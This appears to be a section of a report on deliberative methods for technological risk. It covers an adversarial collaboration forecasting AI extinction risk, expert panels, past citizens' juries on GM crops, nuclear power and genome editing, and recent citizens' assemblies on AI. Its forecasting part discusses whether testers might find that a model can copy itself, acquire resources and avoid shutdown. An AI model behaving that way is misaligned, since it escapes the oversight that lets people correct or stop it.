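In April and May 2023 the institute tried a more intensive method, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It matched 11 sceptics with 11 concerned participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them. Because the organisers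 chose people for their disagreement, neither side's figures represent any wider group.

The sceptics began with a set of readings on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views, then looked for the source of their disagreement. Staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls, and most of the remaining discussion was on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

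The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned: median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned: mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics: median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics: mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The discussions accounted for little of even this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring. The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so they had not clearly moved in either direction. Yet both sides could summarise the other's arguments well by the end, which counts against the idea that they disagreed only because they hadn't understood each other. Kestin and Soares saw newcomers at the Harvard book talk move much further in an hour, but the size of a shift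 doesn't indicate its accuracy.

Such stubbornness is also common outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, and only about 34% reported that anyone's beliefs had clearly changed.

### Looking for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. The participants looked mainly for cruxes that would have an answer by 2030. They and the staff produced about 250 ideas, made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them, and studied four in depth.

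To measure how good a crux is, researchers ask for a forecast of the catastrophe under each answer. If c is the chance of a "yes", a consistent person's current estimate must equal

c × (estimate if yes) + (1 − c) × (estimate if no).

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2% and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%, so the average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is still 25%. The crux is fairly strong because either answer would change her estimate.

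One of the best cruxes the project found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.5.

The effect is so small partly because the sceptics thought a "yes" very unlikely. Karger says they gave it about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. By the formula, a "no" would lower their estimate only to about 0.09%. A question like this is useful as a warning, because a "yes" would make both sides more worried, but years without a "yes" would barely change the sceptics' estimate.

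Other cruxes mattered mostly to one side. For the concerned participants, these were progress in making AI systems safe and a major war that might set off a race to build them. For the sceptics, they were new lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power. Both sides would also update their views if their own peers did. Near-term economic effects, a common subject of public debate, were poor cruxes.

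The two groups disagreed more about timing than about the distant outcome. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. This gap reflected deeper disagreements that no event before 2030 was likely to settle. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps because the probabilities of the steps have to be multiplied together.

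### The expert panel

The institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in summer 2025 and will run for three years. The panel collects forecasts and the written reasons for them but doesn't bring people together to argue, so it is mainly useful for showing how opinion shifts as AI changes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts in the early surveys expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast those effects would come. The eighth survey asked again about AI's impact by 2040, as described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. This was the first time panelists had updated their answers to a question from the opening survey.

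In May and June 2026 the panel considered catastrophes in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's estimates for those that AI causes, depending on how fast AI advances up to 2030:

| Progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
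| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the 10% is below the 12% that AI specialists gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. AI has since advanced faster than they expected, so the two projects most likely recruited different experts. An organiser who tells a citizens' panel "what experts think" is therefore also choosing whom to count as an expert.

The order of the groups changes for smaller disasters. Superforecasters who doubt that AI will end humanity evidently don't think it is safe. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

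### Can accuracy be the standard?

Nobody can check the accuracy of extinction forecasts in time. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned before the tournament that forecasting contests are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Waiting until 2100 would hardly help. If humanity survives, a forecast of 0.38% scores 0.00001 and a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009, both close to the perfect score of 0. Survival is also only about 1.03 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one, so it would take more than a hundred equally dangerous periods, all without an extinction, to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1.

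Very small probabilities are also hard to state reliably. In a survey that accompanied the tournament, members of the public gave a 2% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The researchers then showed them the true probabilities of several rare events, and the median answer fell to one in 30 million. When the researchers removed the rarest examples, several people picked the lowest number still on the list. Experts and superforecasters may be steadier, but nobody had tested them this way when Karger described the result in 2024.

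A good record on short-range questions is only limited evidence of accuracy on long-range ones. Most research on forecasting skill covers periods of up to two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which experts still beat simple historical averages on some questions after 25 years, although their accuracy had fallen a great deal by then. Nobody knows how much further accuracy falls over 75 years.

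One reply is to score forecasts of intermediate indicators, such as whether a model can evade shutdown, and give more weight to people who predict them well. This is sound in principle, but the tournament's indicators mostly failed to separate worried people from unworried ones. In a post for the institute, Avital Morris points out that if both groups expect the same events by 2030, those events can't show who is right about 2100. She proposes that opponents agree beforehand on which results would change their estimates. Some of the tournament's 2030 questions may separate the groups a little. For example, specialists gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while superforecasters gave 1%.

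Another reply, suggested by Morris, is to ask how likely a catastrophe is if society adopts a particular policy. This would supply the two probabilities needed to compare risk with and without a pause, and it would make Chris's worry about foreign developers explicit. But the answers might not show the effect of the policy itself. Congress might pass a pause only after a frightening accident, in which case forecasters could rightly expect more danger if a pause passes, even if the pause itself reduced the danger. To isolate the pause's effect, forecasters have to estimate what the law would change with everything else about the world held fixed.

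Even accurate forecasts can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Ana and Ben agree on every probability but vote differently. Conversely, people who spend months arguing over a probability may already agree on policy. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that policy should be the same for a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as for a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

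### What a lay assembly could use

Since the public sample forecast so much less accurately than the tournament's participants, an assembly has little reason to produce its own probability of extinction. It can instead ask whether its recommendation depends on whose probability is right. Suppose a pause would cut the risk by a quarter, as Ana's figures imply. On the specialists' forecast of 3%, the pause reduces the risk by 0.75 percentage points, which makes it worthwhile for anyone who thinks extinction is more than about 133 times as bad as the delay. On the superforecasters' 0.38%, the threshold is about 1,050 times. Someone who puts the ratio at 5,000 can therefore support the pause on either forecast, but someone who puts it at 500 has to decide which group to believe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used the tournament's forecasts to weigh the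 benefits of research against its dangers, and its results also changed considerably with the choice of group.

Some of the working methods would be easy to transfer. Members could write down their estimates privately before anyone speaks, so that the first confident speaker doesn't sway everyone else's. They could use percentages, because "a low risk" may mean 15% to one person and one in a million to another. They could also practise on short questions with known answers. In the earlier forecasting contests, teams did better than individuals, so discussion need not harm accuracy. According to *Research summary prediction polling*, the best teams also wrote more and longer explanations and comments.

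Other methods need more time. The typical sceptic in the adversarial collaboration put in two working weeks, which few assemblies can ask of their members. But an assembly could have its expert witnesses do part of this work in public. Before rebutting an opponent, each witness would summarise the opponent's case to the opponent's satisfaction, and then say what evidence would change their own mind. Members could base their recommendations on the answers, for instance by proposing that development slow down if independent testers find that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

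## Deliberation on earlier technological risks

Governments and researchers asked ordinary people about nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and genome editing long before anyone proposed a citizens' assembly on AI. In each case, the science was complex and specialists disagreed about the risks. The formats ranged from open meetings to panels chosen by lot, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what helps people reach well-justified views.

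### Danish consensus conferences

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, developed the consensus conference in the late 1980s. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, traces it to an American format from 1977 in which experts assessed medical technologies. The Danes gave lay citizens the central role instead. They wanted to show policymakers how a new technology would affect society, and to start an informed public debate about it.

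*The Danish Consensus Conference* (Perko, 2025) describes panels of 12 to 16 members. The Board chose the members from volunteers, aiming for a mix of backgrounds. They studied the subject over two weekends, questioned witnesses at a public conference, and wrote a document that they all accepted.

In 1992 a panel considered genetic engineering in animal breeding. The Context Institute reports that the panel's members cross-examined experts for several days before announcing their verdict to the national press. They thought it "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new pets but ethical to use the same methods to develop a cancer treatment. Another panel wanted strict risk assessment of GM organisms but not a complete ban, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects. A poll asking whether people were for or against genetic engineering would have missed both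 distinctions.

The conferences had some influence. After a 1987 conference on gene technology, parliament decided not to fund work on animals in a research programme, and the Context Institute says the 1992 verdict affected later legislation. Joss surveyed and interviewed members of parliament for *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998), and concluded that this kind of participation should assist political decisions, not replace them. But influence on parliament doesn't show that the panel members reasoned well, and a consensus document doesn't record how many of them had doubts. The government dissolved the Board in 2011, after more than 20 conferences, and a private foundation took over its work.

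### Open meetings and recruited groups in Britain

In 2003, the British government funded a much larger exercise, a six-week national debate called *GM Nation?*, and appointed an independent board to run it. Supermarkets had already withdrawn a GM product, campaigners had attacked trial crops, and the "mad cow" crisis of the 1990s had damaged trust in official science. The debate's official evaluators, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), describe its two parts in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*. One was open to the public, and the other, much smaller, used recruited participants.

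| | Open part | Recruited groups |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 20,000 people at more than 600 meetings, plus visitors to a website | 77 people in ten groups |
| Selection | Anyone could take part | Organisers recruited a broad cross-section of the population |
| Information | Official booklets and whatever people heard at their meeting | Official material, plus two weeks of their own research, which they recorded in diaries |
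| Measurement | 36,553 questionnaires, from the meetings and the website | The same questionnaire at each of two meetings |

The recruited groups also excluded people who already knew a lot about the GM controversy or were involved in it, according to The Open University.

Of the people who returned questionnaires, 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, according to a copy of the results in GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* (2003). Straight after the debate, interviewers surveyed 1,363 people chosen to match the population. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Many of them saw both sides, as 85% thought too little was known about long-term effects on health and 56% thought GM crops could benefit developing countries. According to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), the evaluators concluded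 that *GM Nation?* had overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling.

It takes surprisingly little self-selection to produce a gap like this. If a share s of the public opposes GM food, and opponents are r times as likely as everyone else to return a questionnaire, then opponents' share of the responses is

rs / (rs + 1 − s).

With s = 0.36, that share reaches 54% when r is about 2.1. This is only an illustration, because the survey and the questionnaire asked different questions, but it suggests that opponents need only have been about twice as likely to respond as everyone else. The same formula applies to an open consultation on AI. If the 8% of Americans who think AI is developing too slowly were ten times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would send in 47% of the replies.

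Collecting more questionnaires would not have helped, because the respondents selected themselves. A random sample of 36,553 people would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but that calculation doesn't apply here.

The board intended the recruited groups as a check on the open meetings, and it reported that their members' attitudes hardened as they learned more. Although recruitment was better than in the open meetings, this is weak evidence of what an informed public would think. The groups had only 77 members, and there was no comparison group that answered the questionnaire twice without attending, so news coverage could have caused the change. Deliberation was also limited, because members did much of their research alone, when they could easily have chosen sources they already agreed with, and had no panel of opposing experts to question.

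Some of the most useful evidence also reached participants too late. It came from reviews of the science and economics that the government had commissioned to run alongside the debate. The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Conduct of the GM public debate* called the exercise innovative but a missed opportunity, partly because of this delay. Michael Meacher, the environment minister until that June, later told The Open University that the debate was "parsimonious" because the government didn't want many people to take part.

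In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize in principle, with conditions, but its maker soon withdrew it. Frewer and Rowe, in *Public engagement in policy decisions*, describe the debate's effect on policy as doubtful. They note that international and legal obligations limited what ministers could do with the result, and that participants and the wider public were cynical about whether the debate would matter.

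### South Korea's unfinished reactors

South Korea's 2017 deliberation began with a much narrower question: whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had promised in his campaign to scrap them. When work stopped that June, they were 29.5% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion), according to Nuclear Engineering International. The public was divided, so Moon set up a committee to organise a deliberative poll.

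The committee first surveyed about 20,000 people by phone, and from the 5,981 who were willing to take part it chose 500 to reflect the population. Participedia reports that 478 came to an orientation day in September and that 471 answered the final survey. Each participant received a 70-page book. The committee wrote the chapters on the process and on nuclear power in general, and the leading organisations on each side wrote a chapter arguing for or against finishing the reactors. Over the following weeks and a final three-day session, participants heard and questioned competing experts and talked in small groups, as The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) describes.

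In the committee's first survey, 36.6% favoured finishing the reactors, 27.6% favoured stopping and 35.8% were undecided. In its last survey, 59.5% favoured finishing and 40.5% favoured stopping. Both sides gained support, so most of the change probably came from undecided people making up their minds.

Although the panel backed finishing the reactors, a little over half of its members still wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2017). Someone can want fewer reactors in the long run and still think it wasteful to abandon two that are nearly a third built. Money already spent is not in itself a reason to continue, but it means finishing costs less than starting again. By asking about both, the committee let people separate a decision about one site from their view of the technology.

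Moon had promised to accept the result, and he did. Construction resumed, and the government kept its plan to phase out nuclear power gradually.

About 94% of those invited completed the process, compared with 38.9% in Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots. But about 70% of the people in the first survey had been unwilling to take part, and random selection can't correct for that. South Korea later used deliberation to decide college entrance policy, with poor results, according to an article published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

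### Nuclear waste in South Australia

In 2016 the state of South Australia considered earning money by storing high-level nuclear waste from other countries. An official inquiry had supported the idea, and the state government asked a citizens' jury under what circumstances, if any, to pursue it. More than 300 randomly selected jurors met over three weekends, according to The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016). They could draw on more than 100 witnesses, including experts on safety, economics and the environment as well as Aboriginal representatives.

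Two thirds of the jurors rejected the nuclear waste plan "under any circumstances", and the other third would have pursued it on certain conditions. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* reports that the majority cited too little information, a lack of Aboriginal consent and an unconvincing economic case. In its report, the jury also said it distrusted the government's ability to build, run and regulate the site, according to SBS's *Jury knocks back SA nuclear dump proposal*.

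A juror could accept every engineering estimate and still vote no out of distrust. The waste would stay dangerous for many thousands of years, so its safety depends on whoever looks after it as well as on the rock around it. Distrust therefore doesn't show that a juror failed to engage with the science. We can't tell from the vote how many jurors accepted the estimates and still voted no, or how many had made up their minds before they arrived.

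The premier, Jay Weatherill, first said that the debate was not over. The opposition party then came out against the plan, and within months he called it "dead", according to an article reposted on Linksunten, an activist website. The jury probably contributed, but its influence is hard to separate from the opposition's.

### Juries on genome editing

The question for the UK's jury on editing human embryos was much easier to agree to. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) describes the jury's four days of discussion in September 2022. The 22 jurors were patients with genetic disorders, relatives and carers, according to Involve, a charity that helped to run the jury. They were asked whether a government should ever consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious genetic conditions. Jurors had to say yes if they could imagine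 even one circumstance in which it should, and a yes committed the government only to considering a change. The jury voted yes and made 15 recommendations, including on transparency and equal access to treatment.

Organisers chose the jurors to reflect the patients eligible for genomic medicine, not the whole country. That makes sense for learning what patients think, since they know what it is like to live with the conditions, but it can't show what the wider public would accept. The equivalent for AI would be a panel made up only of people whom an AI system had helped or harmed.

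*Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (Curato, Parry and van Dijk, 2023) examines the jury from the perspectives of jurors, facilitators, organisers and experts. The jury's effect on policy is less clear. A critic points out in Network23's *What's the use of the UK Citizens jury on human embryo editing?* (2024) that a promised briefing for policymakers had still not appeared and that nobody knew whether policymakers had received the results.

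Australia's 2021 jury had 23 members. Participedia reports that organisers used random sampling, balanced by demographics and viewpoint. This is a good approach for a panel too small to include every opinion by chance. The jurors' reasoning, as measured by the Deliberative Reason Index, improved more than a control group's.

### When balanced information divides people

Most of these events assumed that balanced information would help. An experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, suggests that balanced information alone can push people's opinions further apart. Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 1,862 Americans in December 2006 for *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*. More than 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology.

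The researchers used questionnaires to sort people by their values. "Individualists" prefer to leave people and markets alone, while "communitarians" put more weight on shared responsibility. "Hierarchs" are comfortable with differences in authority and status, and "egalitarians" are not. About 1,500 people read only a neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read two paragraphs in random order, one about benefits, such as new treatments and cheaper energy, and one about risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then compared the risks with the benefits on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

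| | Definition only | Balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

The overall average hardly differed with the information, so the effect was visible only when the researchers sorted people by values. Hierarchical individualists were slightly more worried than egalitarian communitarians without the information but clearly less worried with it, a shift of 0.32 points in the gap between the groups. Braman and colleagues explain this by "cultural cognition", the tendency to believe that activities we admire are safe and activities we dislike are dangerous.

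The effect was small. Each group differed by about a twentieth of the scale's range, and the result was significant at the 5% level only on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass than a two-tailed one. The participants also read two paragraphs alone on a screen and could not ask questions.

A follow-up experiment suggests a remedy. Kahan and Rejeski (2009) report in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* that when fictional experts made the arguments, people tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whatever position that expert took. People's views converged when both sides included experts who seemed to share their values. An AI panel could therefore invite a business-minded witness who wants strict rules and an egalitarian who doesn't, so that members can't pick a side just by choosing the witness most like them.

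### Does facilitated discussion prevent the split?

The closest test is the National Citizens' Technology Forum, held in March 2008, in which groups in six American cities discussed using nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. *Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011) reports that organisers advertised for participants, chose 89 of more than 350 applicants, and paid them $500 each. Participants read a 61-page briefing, met for two weekends with a facilitator, and questioned experts during nine two-hour online sessions. Each group then wrote a report by consensus.

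Participants learned a lot. Their average score on six factual questions rose from 4.0 to 5.3. Cobb also used a stricter score, which ran from −6 to 12 and rewarded confident right answers and penalised confident wrong ones. This score rose from 3.7 to 9.0.

Opinions moved in both directions. Before the forum, 6% thought the risks of enhancement exceeded the benefits, 23% thought the reverse and 55% had no opinion. Afterwards, 28% thought the risks were greater, 46% thought the benefits were, and only 3% had no opinion. Opposition to particular uses also grew. For instance, the share against implants that send information from one person's brain to another's rose from 30% to 51%. But people's knowledge scores didn't predict how their opinions changed, so the results can't establish that learning the facts changed their minds.

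Cobb found little sign of group polarisation. On the question about risks and benefits, only one of the six groups moved further in the direction it already leaned, and the shift wasn't statistically significant. This is reassuring about pressure to conform, but group polarisation pulls a group's members together, so its absence doesn't tell us whether people with different values moved apart, as Braman and colleagues found. Opinions on risks and benefits did become more spread out in five of the six groups. That could be the effect of cultural cognition, which pushes people with different values apart, or of people simply thinking for themselves. Cobb didn't compare participants by their values, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

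The participants were also unlikely to divide along cultural lines, since they were volunteers and only 9% were Republicans. There was no control group. Evidence from random samples is more encouraging. In deliberative polls on other subjects, the gap between Democrats and Republicans has narrowed. Political Science Now's *Partisan polarization is alive and well, but is it insurmountable?* reports that in one such poll, people with the most extreme positions were the most likely to change them. Facilitated discussion may well prevent the split over new technologies, but a direct test would have to measure people's values first and then randomly assign them either to just read a briefing or to read and discuss it.

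### Comparing the cases

| Case | Recruitment | Question | Questioning of experts | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish conferences | Volunteers, chosen for variety | Broad; the panel wrote its own conclusions | Yes | A public body took the results to parliament |
| *GM Nation?* open meetings | Anyone | Broad | Varied by meeting | Many doubted that the government would listen |
| *GM Nation?* recruited groups | Cross-section without activists | Broad | No | As for the open meetings |
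| South Korea | Random, from willing people | Finish or stop | Yes, from both sides | The president promised to accept the result |
| South Australia | Random | Under what circumstances, if any | Yes, with many witnesses | Low trust in the government that would run the site |
| UK embryo jury | Patients and families | Would any case justify considering a change? | Yes | A genomics education body led it |
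| US nanotechnology forum | Volunteers, chosen for variety | Broad; each group wrote its own conclusions | Yes, mostly online | Nobody in government had promised to respond |

The evidence is clearest on recruitment, because *GM Nation?* and the national survey covered the same subject in the same summer and produced very different results. Open meetings are still useful for finding out which concerns people have, but they are a poor way to find out how many people share them.

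Giving a panel fixed options makes its result easier to use, but can leave out the best option. The South Korean panel could give a clear answer because the government had to either finish the reactors or stop. The Danish panel distinguished between pets and cancer research, which it could not have done on a prewritten ballot. South Australia's question fell between these two approaches, since jurors could refuse outright or set conditions.

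The South Korean organisers also handled disputed science best. Each side wrote its own case, so neither depended on a neutral author to present it fairly, and participants could then question each side about the other's claims. In the recruited groups of *GM Nation?*, a member who found a false claim in a newspaper might never have met anyone able to correct it.

Trust in whoever runs the discussion is different from trust in whoever will carry out the decision. South Australia's jurors were willing to spend three weekends on a process the government had set up, but they did not trust the same government with nuclear waste. Participants in the American forum came away feeling more competent to take part in politics but slightly less confident that officials would listen. Cobb suggests their confidence fell because organisers could promise only to circulate the reports.

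The cases favour South Korea's design, but its results don't prove that its participants reasoned best. Its surveys tracked opinions on a large scale, whereas the study of the much smaller Australian genome jury measured reasoning directly and had a control group. No case combined South Korea's scale with a direct measure of reasoning and a control group.

### What carries over to AI

Random recruitment and the questioning of opposing experts should work much the same way for AI, but the evidence differs. The Shin-Kori 5 and 6 reactors stayed 29.5% complete during the committee's three months of work, and people had decades of experience with other reactors. AI models can change substantially in that time. Organisers could date every factual claim in the briefing and have witnesses from both sides correct the briefing on the final weekend. They could also ask about conditions, such as what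 a developer must demonstrate before releasing a model, because those answers last longer than a judgment about today's models.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. South Australia's jurors could give a lack of information as one reason for refusing, and refusing did little harm because no site existed and the government could return with better evidence. An AI panel would often lack information too, since companies hold much of it, but development would continue while the panel waited. A panel that didn't know enough to decide would therefore also need to say what should happen in the meantime. It might recommend that a company not release a model until outsiders have seen its test results.

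Specialists who disagreed about GM crops and reactors could argue over the same field trials and operating records. Specialists on the most severe AI risks disagree about what counts as evidence. If each side wrote its own chapter, as in South Korea, members might get two accounts with few facts in common, and they would be tempted to trust the author who seemed most like them. Before writing, the two sides could agree on a short list of facts and on which tests or events would count against each side's position.

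*GM Nation?* asked the public about a decision that international rules partly controlled. A national panel on AI would face a similar limit, because it can't decide what foreign developers build. It would have more influence on a question that its own government can act on, such as which tests a model must pass before anyone can sell it there.

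## Citizens' assemblies and juries on AI

Several governments and universities have convened panels of ordinary people to deliberate about AI. The organizers asked mostly about everyday uses, but the panelists faced some of the same obstacles as a panel on advanced AI would, including a fast-moving technology and experts with a stake in it.

The People's Panel on AI met in November 2023, in the week of the UK's AI Safety Summit. Under the plan described in Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023), the Sortition Foundation, which runs civic lotteries, would choose 12 people to follow the AI Fringe, a series of events around the summit, and give their verdict. Belgium ran a larger panel in early 2024, while it chaired meetings of EU ministers. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) published the results in *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within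 the EU*. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) covers an assembly at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. In spring 2026, Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked residents how its departments should use AI (KNKX, *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, 2026). Pop Stefanija and Heyman's *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026) describes a smaller jury in Brussels that considered an AI system for rationing electricity.

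| Event | Members | Time | Question | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel, UK, 2023 | 12 planned | 4 days | The public's priorities for governing AI | 7 recommendations, including a global governing body and retraining for workers |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | 3 weekends | How AI should develop in Europe | 9 key messages, including that AI should help workers without replacing them |
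| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | 4 days | Broad; members chose the issues | 20 proposals by its own count, including a federal AI office and a label for human-made work |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 40 or 29 (accounts differ) | 3 weekends | How the county should use AI | 35 of more than 50 proposals approved, including an oversight board |
| Brussels jury | 20 selected, 9 at the end | 3 days | How an AI system should share out scarce electricity | 7 guiding principles, including help for the disadvantaged |

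University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day "stakeholder assembly" held in Edinburgh in spring 2026. Its 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public, and the university doesn't mention choosing them by lottery. A meeting like this can pool expertise, but it can't show what a cross-section of Scotland would think. The headline refers to one of the event's recommendations, that the UK government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, rather than to the event itself.

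### From remit to report

An assembly starts from a *remit*, the question its members have to answer. A narrow remit produces advice that the authority can use, but lets organisers exclude subjects. Some Snohomish members wanted to discuss the environmental impact of data centres. One of them, Jessica Rhodes, told KNKX that the facilitators were "very dismissive" about this. Jillian Youngblood, whose organisation Civic Genius ran the assembly, said they had to concentrate on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix.

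In Brussels, the researchers told facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should ration electricity at all. One juror complained of "a lot of bias", above all because there was no debate about whether AI was necessary. The question "How should companies release more powerful models safely?" would have the same fault, because it assumes that companies should release such models.

Organisers next choose members by *lottery*. Belgium sent 16,200 letters, received 1,170 positive replies and drew its 60 members from those. Organisers stratified (balanced) the second draw by age, region, socioeconomic situation and other traits, but stratifying can't add people who never volunteered. Belgium sent half its letters to people in less favourable circumstances, yet only 3% of the panel had no more than a primary education, against a target of 7%.

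In Switzerland, only 177 of the 7,000 people invited, or about 2.5%, were willing and able to attend. The lottery corrected for education, so 37.5% of the assembly had a university-level qualification, compared with 49.2% of volunteers. It did not correct for opinions on AI. EPFL had surveyed 734 people, including all the volunteers, about those opinions. It could have checked whether the volunteers were unusually worried or enthusiastic, but its report compares them only by background and politics. In the survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. If those people had been twice as likely to volunteer as everyone else, a random draw would have given them about 31 of the 40 seats instead of 25.

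Dropouts can also unbalance a group. Of the 20 people selected in Brussels, 14 came to the first session and nine to the last, whereas Belgium's national panel lost only three of its 60. Both panels paid their members, so payment alone doesn't explain the difference. The national panel also offered childcare, interpreters and hotel rooms, and its organisers telephoned everyone beforehand.

The *briefing* gives members a common starting point and can shape what they think AI is. Belgium's panel began with demonstrations of 15 applications in fields such as health, defence and the media. The organisers left out how the technology works because they saw the members' expertise as "social and human, not technological". This omission is defensible for questions about jobs or deepfakes, but it would be a serious gap in a discussion of loss of control. The members seem to have noticed the gap, since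 they recommended that people learn where an AI system's data comes from and how it is trained.

Organisers can bias the *expert hearings* by leaving people out. Snohomish's speakers included professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway, but no county employees. The county's executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members wrote rules on how staff should use AI without being able to ask them what they used it for or which rules would be unworkable.

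Much of the discussion takes place in *small groups*, where confident speakers can dominate. The Swiss members began by writing their own rules on listening and speaking time, a form of group building, and did an exercise on unequal influence. Belgium rotated people between groups so that they could discuss several themes. But on the third day of the Swiss assembly, the work was divided so that each of five groups took one issue. About eight people drafted the objectives for each issue, and the other 32 had much less say.

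*Drafting* also removes ideas. The Swiss members cut eight clusters of issues to five by merging or dropping some, then kept about two proposals per issue for society and two for politicians. The report was short enough for a politician to read, but it had no place for a concern outside those five issues.

The voting threshold matters a great deal. Members of Snohomish's assembly voted anonymously on their phones, and a proposal needed 80% to pass. One proposal, that AI should be a tool for employees and not replace a whole department, got 79%. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* says the assembly had 40 members, while *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (KNKX and Sanford, 2026) says 29. A 79% result would have been impossible with 40 voters, because 31 votes would be 77.5% and 32 would be 80%. With 29 voters, 23 votes would be 79.3%, so the proposal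 seems to have failed by one vote. Perhaps 40 people started and 29 stayed, since National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that 40 began work in early May.

A high threshold stops a bare majority from speaking for everyone, but it favours proposals that few people oppose. Among Americans, 64% think AI is developing too fast. If an assembly's members were divided the same way and everyone in that 64% voted to slow AI down, the proposal would still fail. Snohomish approved a rule that the county must tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, but 90% of respondents to EPFL's survey supported a similar rule before any deliberation. Disputed proposals show more about what deliberation adds, so it is useful that Snohomish's final report included those with 50% to 80% support.

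An assembly's report can make its members look more united or more certain than they were. Belgium's panel voted on each message separately and printed the objections. One member abstained on the message about human oversight of AI, although he agreed with its content, because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate. The Swiss members watched the final edits on a large screen and approved the wording. Even so, their report refers to 20 proposals but lists only 19.

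After an assembly delivers its report, its members need a response to their proposals. Before the Snohomish assembly, the Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026) said the council was expected to explain which proposals it would and wouldn't adopt, and why. Jared Mead, one of the two councillors behind the assembly, told Sanford in June that the council probably couldn't adopt them all.

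### Using fiction to discuss an unfamiliar system

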